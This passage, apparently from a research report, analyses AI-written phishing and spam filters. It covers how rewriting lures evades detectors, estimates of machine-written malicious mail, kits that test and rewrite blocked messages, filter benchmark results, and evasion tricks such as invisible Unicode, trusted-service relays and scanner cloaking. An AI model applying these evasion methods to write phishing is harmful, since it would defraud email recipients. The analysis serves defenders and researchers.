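Evasion should weaken a lure when the detector reacts to the features that make people trust the lure. The commercial detector in the study by Yuan and colleagues compared a page's appearance with that of known brands. To get past it, a phisher has to make the page look less like the real one, for example by blurring the logo, and people notice that too.

Something similar could happen in email. The rewrites that got past detectors in the 2025 benchmark by Chen and colleagues tended to make vaguer requests, which may get fewer passwords. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 180 working adults in the US, who knew they were rating simulated phishing emails written by GPT-4o. Several participants found messages unconvincing because they were vague, and others disliked wrong details, such as a request for lesson plans sent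 to someone who doesn't write any. Participants also tended to like offers and rewards, which drew 72 favourable comments out of 95, but a phisher might have to drop offers and rewards to get past a filter.

But people distrust many of the same things that detectors do, so removing them could help a message get past both. In the same survey, 123 of 161 comments on the requested action gave it as a reason for suspicion, often because the email asked for a password or a credential check. Comments on urgency were almost evenly split. A phisher who tones down the request and the pressure may therefore lose little. Personal details can also make a message more convincing without necessarily making it look more like phishing to a filter. As the emails gave more detail about the recipient's work, the share of participants who said they would open the link rose from 31.9% to 43.0%.

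The field trials also give some support to this view. The machine-written emails that got 54% of recipients to click had all passed ordinary filters, while some of the crude spam had not. In a separate check in Braunschweig, the university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 messages. The links in those messages led to harmless training pages, so the filter had less to find than in a real attack.

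In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026), 70 people rated how suspicious emails looked on a scale from 1 to 5. Machine-written phishing averaged 2.75 and real phishing 4.44. The group that saw the machine-written phishing gave genuine office emails from Enron an average of 3.11, rating them slightly more suspicious than the phishing. The raters were not the intended recipients of the messages, and twenty-year-old office emails may look odd today.

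Rewriting a lure to evade a detector probably loses a phisher few clicks, especially when the message can offer something plausible, such as a research project, and leave the request for later. The phisher may lose victims after the click, because someone who clicks on a vague invitation still has to type in a password or send money. Of these field trials, only the one by Bethany and colleagues measured anything beyond the click. In that trial, clicks led to entered data twice as often for the best pretext as for the worst.

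If evasion loses the phisher nothing at either step, the phisher can send messages that resemble more of ordinary mail, which lowers the best accuracy any detector can reach. Even if evasion loses some clicks, the phisher will usually still evade. Suppose a detector misses 5% of unmodified phishing and 50% of phishing rewritten to get past it. Of 10,000 messages sent, 500 arrive if unmodified and 5,000 if rewritten. If one recipient in ten clicks, the phisher gets 50 clicks or 500. If rewriting halves the click rate, the phisher still gets 250, and rewriting gains clicks unless it cuts the click rate by 90% or more. With the click rate halved, the false negative rate rises tenfold but clicks rise only fivefold, so the detector's error rate overstates the increase in harm.

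## Deployed filters and attackers observed in practice

In theory and in small trials, phishers gain by rewriting their messages. Researchers have to look at real mail to see whether phishers do this at scale, and most of what outsiders know about that mail comes from the companies that filter it.

### How much malicious mail do language models write?

In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Barracuda, which sells email filters and took part in the study, had flagged all of them as unwanted or malicious.

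Nobody can be certain whether a person or a machine wrote any one of these emails, but people almost certainly wrote those sent before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The share of these earlier emails that a detector of machine-written text flags is therefore its false positive rate. Hao and colleagues measured this rate for three detectors and also tested them on machine-written emails of their own. They took their main figures from the most precise detector.

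The false positive rate turns the detector's output into a minimum:

share written by machines ≥ share flagged − false positive rate

If a detector flags 52% of the mail and has a false positive rate of 1%, machines wrote at least 51% of it. If the detector catches only 80% of machine-written text, the true share is about 65%. The 51% minimum could be too high if the false positive rate has risen unnoticed since 2022 because human writing has changed, for instance because more people use grammar software.

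Hao and colleagues estimate that by April 2025 language models wrote at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise in this collection. Part of the difference may arise because detectors miss model-written one-line openers, which contain little evidence of who wrote them. Neither figure covers phishing as a whole.

The collection also leaves out messages that Barracuda's filters missed. If language models wrote half of all business email compromise messages, and the filters caught 95% of the human-written ones but only 15% of the machine-written ones, machine-written messages would make up 14% of those caught, the same share as in the study. A gap that wide in catch rates seems unlikely, but caught mail alone can't rule it out.

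According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the machine-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the others, but conveyed no more urgency. Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails and have not changed their strategies. That fits the university trial in which the pretext mattered far more than the writer.

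Some of the spam messages were reworded versions of each other. Barracuda suggests that attackers are testing which wording gets past filters and attracts more clicks. The variants alone don't establish this, because an attacker who only wanted to avoid sending identical copies would also produce them, without learning from the results.

No estimate of this kind seems to exist for 2026. The closest is a report by the security company Huntress, described in Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026). Huntress found no two identical lures across hundreds of incidents and took this as a sign that attackers were using generative AI. The finding supports that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because simple template software can also vary a message.

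### Kits that test a message before sending it

The game models assume an attacker who looks for a version of a message that passes the filter, and criminals can now buy software advertised as doing this. One example is SpamGPT, a kit sold on underground forums. *SpamGPT*, by the data security company Varonis, gives its price as $5,000. The kit looks like an ordinary email marketing service. KnowBe4's *New AI-Driven Phishing Platform Automates Attack Campaigns* (2025) lists the sections that Varonis described, including one that tests deliverability, or whether a message reaches the inbox.

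Varonis is the source for these features, but it is the sellers who claim that the kit makes it easy to get past filters. Security Boulevard's *SpamGPT Amps Up Enterprise Email Security Threats* (2025) reports that they advertise it as "a game-changer for cybercriminals". A deliverability test also shows only whether an email gets through, so someone still has to decide what to change.

Abnormal AI, another security company, says that a second kit, InboxPrime AI, checks a draft for common triggers, such as problematic keywords or suspicious links, and proposes corrections. The kit therefore relies on a list of features thought to trigger filters, which is a crude substitute for a real filter.

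TheMailer goes furthest in adapting to filters. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that this $6,000 kit tests messages against spam filters and rewrites the blocked ones until they pass. It is also supposed to remove patterns typical of machine-written text. Lowd and Meek studied this search in 2005, but here a language model chooses the changes. These features don't show how often the kit succeeds, how many attempts it needs or whether people still fall for the rewritten messages.

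The $6,000 price would not deter many attackers. At the 33 cents per delivered message estimated from the Braunschweig trial, an attacker would earn it back after about 18,000 delivered messages, though a bulk phisher would probably need more.

What an attacker can learn from a phishing kit's test messages depends on the filter they are tested against. A copy of a filter on the attacker's own computer allows unlimited free attempts, but it may not behave like the filter at the target company. A test mailbox at a large provider shows how that provider's filter actually responds, but the provider also receives every failed attempt and can use these messages as training data if it can work out which ones are tests.

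Evidence of actual harm comes from services that the authorities or Microsoft have shut down. *Microsoft takes down AI-boosted phishing tool that hit 12,000 accounts* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports two arrests and the seizure of dozens of websites behind EvilTokens. The 12,000 accounts are evidence that the service worked, but not of how much AI contributed. New services keep appearing, such as Athena StealthRoute, which has an "AI Studio" for writing lures, according to *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures* (Maundrill, 2026).

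Shutting down a phishing service can reduce phishing more than a better detector can. Microsoft reported in July that phishing linked to the service Tycoon2FA had fallen by 92% from its earlier average after Microsoft led an operation against it in March 2026. The service's customers could not replace its infrastructure as quickly as they could reword a message, which took seconds. Phishing as a whole rose sharply again at the end of September, so the benefit may have been temporary.

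### Old tricks and careless work

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers searched email for instructions hidden in invisible characters, a way to attack language models, and found ordinary phishing instead (Microsoft, 2026). The sender had put the invisible characters inside financial words such as "funding" so that filters that match whole words would miss them. Early spammers did the same with punctuation.

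The Hacker News' *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (2026) reports 1 to 2.37 million messages each weekday and almost none at weekends. The campaign ran at this level for about three months, until mid-May. That adds up to roughly 70 to 170 million messages, a small share of the 7.6 billion phishing emails Microsoft counted in a single quarter.

The trick works only against filters that look for exact words. If software removes the invisible characters first, a transformer reads "funding" as usual. The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used* describes the campaign as a failure, but the attacker continued it for about 14 weeks, so either some messages were getting through or nobody was checking. Neither fits the well-informed attacker in the game models, who drops a disguise as soon as it stops working.

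Microsoft connects this campaign with an earlier one that sent thousands of AI-generated emails through a commercial marketing platform to people applying for small business loans. The attackers may therefore have had access to a language model and still used a trick from the early days of spam.

Padding, the trick in the first game model, has also turned up again, this time on a web page rather than in the email. In August 2026, testers found a fake invoice whose link led to a page filled with decoy code and hidden text. An automated scanner visiting the page would have found mostly harmless material.

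Other attackers use AI badly. *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports examples that Selena Larson, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, described at a conference in November 2026. One group, TA4903, used to impersonate US government bodies with sophisticated lures, but since it adopted AI tools, its emails often don't match their subject lines or attachments, and some have no text at all. Its AI-built phishing sites are simple and look alike, which makes them easier to spot. Larson also thinks that perfect grammar can make a lure less believable, because real people make mistakes. In the trials on people, however, machine-written lures did about as well as a professional's, which offers little support for that last point.

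Proofpoint's *2026* (2026), from December, also concludes that the reality of the year was "much sloppier" than the warnings suggested. Six weeks earlier, the company had argued nearly the opposite. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) presents Proofpoint's case that AI is removing the signals filters have relied on for years, along with its product for judging what a message is trying to achieve.

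Both can be true, because they describe different attackers. Larson's examples also come from attacks that Proofpoint recognised as AI-assisted, and an email with an empty body is much easier to recognise than one that reads like a normal enquiry. Sloppy cases are therefore probably overrepresented, but nobody knows by how much.

### How deployed filters do in tests

Virus Bulletin, an independent testing organisation, compares commercial email filters every quarter. In its September 2026 test (Răileanu and Luca, 2026, *VBSpam email security comparative review*), Bitdefender's filter caught 99.970% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged no legitimate mail. Six of the ten full products in the public test won the higher award, which requires a spam catch rate of at least 99.5% and no false positives on legitimate mail, and three won the lower one.

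The June test ran for 16 days in May, and the products received 97,781 spam emails, 1,177 legitimate ones and 53 newsletters. Of the spam, 11,004 emails linked to a phishing or malware site and count as phishing. Every product received the same emails in real time and could see the original sender's network address, so it could use the sender's reputation as well as the text. The table gives the June results from Răileanu and Luca.

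| Filter | Phishing caught | Legitimate mail flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Net at Work NoSpamProxy | 99.99% | 0 of 1,177 |
| SEPPmail.cloudfilter | 99.97% | 0 |
| Fortinet FortiMail | 99.95% | 0 |
| N-able (two products) | 99.95% | 0 |
| Bitdefender | 99.94% | 0 |
| Bluepex | 99.87% | 0 |
| Coro | 99.84% | 0 |
| Zoho Mail | 99.52% | 0 |
| Rspamd Premium | 94.14% | 2 |
| Rspamd, open-source version | 54.81% | 39 |

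Bitdefender's phishing catch rate shows no sign of decline over the past year. It was 99.997% in September 2025 (Virus Bulletin, 2025), 100% that December, 99.940% in both March and June 2026, and 99.970% in September 2026. Each test includes about 11,000 phishing emails, so the gap between 99.94% and 100% is about seven messages.

These figures are far better than the laboratory results for detectors that read only the text, where rewriting a message once was often enough to get it through. The test differs from the laboratory in several ways that help the filters. Much of the spam comes from networks of trap addresses, which exist only to collect it. These addresses receive bulk campaigns, but not a message that a language model has written for one accountant at one company. A vendor with many customers may also have seen a bulk campaign elsewhere before the test copy arrives, which gives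 it evidence about the campaign that a single message does not contain.

The phishing category also excludes emails that ask only for a reply, because they contain no link, although most business email compromise starts this way. None of the senders adapted to the products in the test. The results therefore measure how well the filters handle the bulk of current phishing, which is what most people receive, but they are weak evidence of how the filters would perform against a determined attacker with a kit like TheMailer.

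The zeros in the last column also don't rule out a small false positive rate. A filter with a true rate of 0.25% would have about a one in twenty chance of letting all 1,177 legitimate emails through. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 legitimate emails without an error. Bitdefender had no false positives in September 2025, June 2026 or September 2026, so if the three tests were of similar size, together they come close to ruling out a rate that high. Virus Bulletin doesn't publish results for the other half of the products, which took part privately, so the public table may look better than the market as a whole.

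Microsoft and Google, the largest providers, aren't in the table. Microsoft has run its own benchmark on real mail since July 2025, and the latest edition is *Latest Microsoft Defender email security benchmarking insights* (Lefferts, 2026). In the previous edition, Microsoft (2026) reported that between February and April 2026 its Defender filter caught about 96% of the messages that filters identified and removed after they reached an inbox.

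The 96% is Defender's share of the phishing messages that filters removed after delivery. If 1,000 phishing messages reached inboxes and filters later removed 100 of them, 96 thanks to Defender, the benchmark would show 96% even though 900 remained. It also doesn't measure how much legitimate mail a filter removed by mistake.

A better way to find out what Microsoft's filter misses is to send it mail known to be bad. Virus Bulletin's *VB ESA* (2026) does something like this for filters that companies add to Microsoft 365, measuring how much each one catches beyond what Microsoft's own filter stops. Such a test would be most useful for evaluating transformer-based detectors if it included machine-written messages aimed at particular people, which trap addresses can't supply.

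### Signals other than wording

Deployed filters combine the text with the sender checks, links and sending history described earlier. They also use a third sender check, DMARC, which requires the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the one the recipient sees. Volume is another signal, since a new domain that suddenly sends a million messages is suspicious whatever the text. Rewording a message changes only its text, so an attacker has to deal with the other signals in another way.

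Attackers usually respond by sending through a service that filters treat as trusted. In one of the June samples, a phisher put a false warning about a Danish web domain into a support ticket in Jira, a work-tracking product. Jira's owner, Atlassian, then sent the notification, so it had a valid signature and came from a sender with a good reputation. In another, the phisher wrote from a Microsoft 365 account that had probably been hijacked. The email passed all three sender checks, and Microsoft's filter rated it as unlikely to be spam. Its text was a short request to process an order, and the link was in an attached Word document.

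The September samples were similar. The false invoice came through Amazon's email service from a domain with a valid signature. Its link led to a page that recorded the visitor's browser and time zone before redirecting them. A scanner that didn't look like a real victim might never have reached the fraud.

Conserved features, such as the destination of a link, are less useful than the theory suggests because the filter has to be able to see them. It can't use them if the page shows harmless content to scanners or becomes malicious only after delivery. Checking links again when someone clicks, or removing messages after delivery, gives the filter a second chance to stop the attack.

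Proofpoint described a campaign that avoided nearly every detection signal. An attacker wrote to more than 30 estate agents at the same company, each time from a different real mailbox, about a different property and in different words. The first messages asked ordinary questions, such as whether a viewing was possible that week. Every conversation ended with an invitation to a video meeting. In one thread, the invitation arrived 13 minutes after an enquiry sent at 2:58 a.m., and its link used a genuine google.com address that redirected to an unrelated site.

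None of the senders had written before, so there was no history to compare. Estate agents get mail from strangers all day and can't block it, and flagging every unfamiliar sender would flag too many legitimate enquiries. The 30 conversations had the final request in common, but a provider could see that only by comparing them with each other. The account comes from a company that sells a product for this problem, and it doesn't establish that a language model wrote the messages, though writing 30 plausible enquiries by hand would have taken much longer.

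Filters sometimes let a phishing email through despite having the right signal, because companies can set exceptions that override the filter, usually to stop it from blocking mail they want. According to Touil (2026), in *Microsoft*, such exceptions applied to 63% of the emails that impersonated familiar business services in September 2026, even though the emails had failed the sender checks. Microsoft also warned about these overrides in its third-quarter report.

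If the exceptions exist because the filter once blocked real invoices, earlier false positives have led to false negatives. A detector's error rates in a test would not show this effect. Microsoft also has a reason to stress the exceptions, because they put part of the responsibility on customers.

### Phishing that nobody counts

Almost every figure for real phishing is based on attacks that were detected or reported. Microsoft's totals cover what its systems identified. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026), from an industry group, covers attacks that its members and the public reported. The FBI received 24,768 complaints about business email compromise in 2025, with losses of about $3.05 billion, and more than 22,000 complaints involving AI, with losses of nearly $900 million. These complaints come from victims who realised what had happened and chose to report it, and victims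 usually can't tell whether a language model wrote the email.

To count missed phishing directly, a provider would need people to check a random sample of delivered mail. Suppose 1% of incoming messages are phishing and the filter misses 1% of those. About one delivered message in 10,000 is phishing, so finding 100 examples would mean reading a million private emails, and the readers would still overlook the most convincing ones. If attackers raised the miss rate to 50%, one delivered message in 200 would be phishing, and a sample of 20,000 would be enough to notice the change. A provider could therefore detect a collapse in its filter by checking fairly few emails, but could not measure a small error rate precisely.

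The companies with the best data on phishing also sell defenses against it. Barracuda's article on machine-written spam recommends AI-based filtering, which Barracuda sells, and Varonis gives similar advice in its account of SpamGPT. That doesn't make their observations wrong, and Larson's remarks at the November conference went against the usual sales pitch. But a vendor has little reason to publish the share of phishing that gets past its own filter after attackers have adapted to it, which is the most important figure for the theory.
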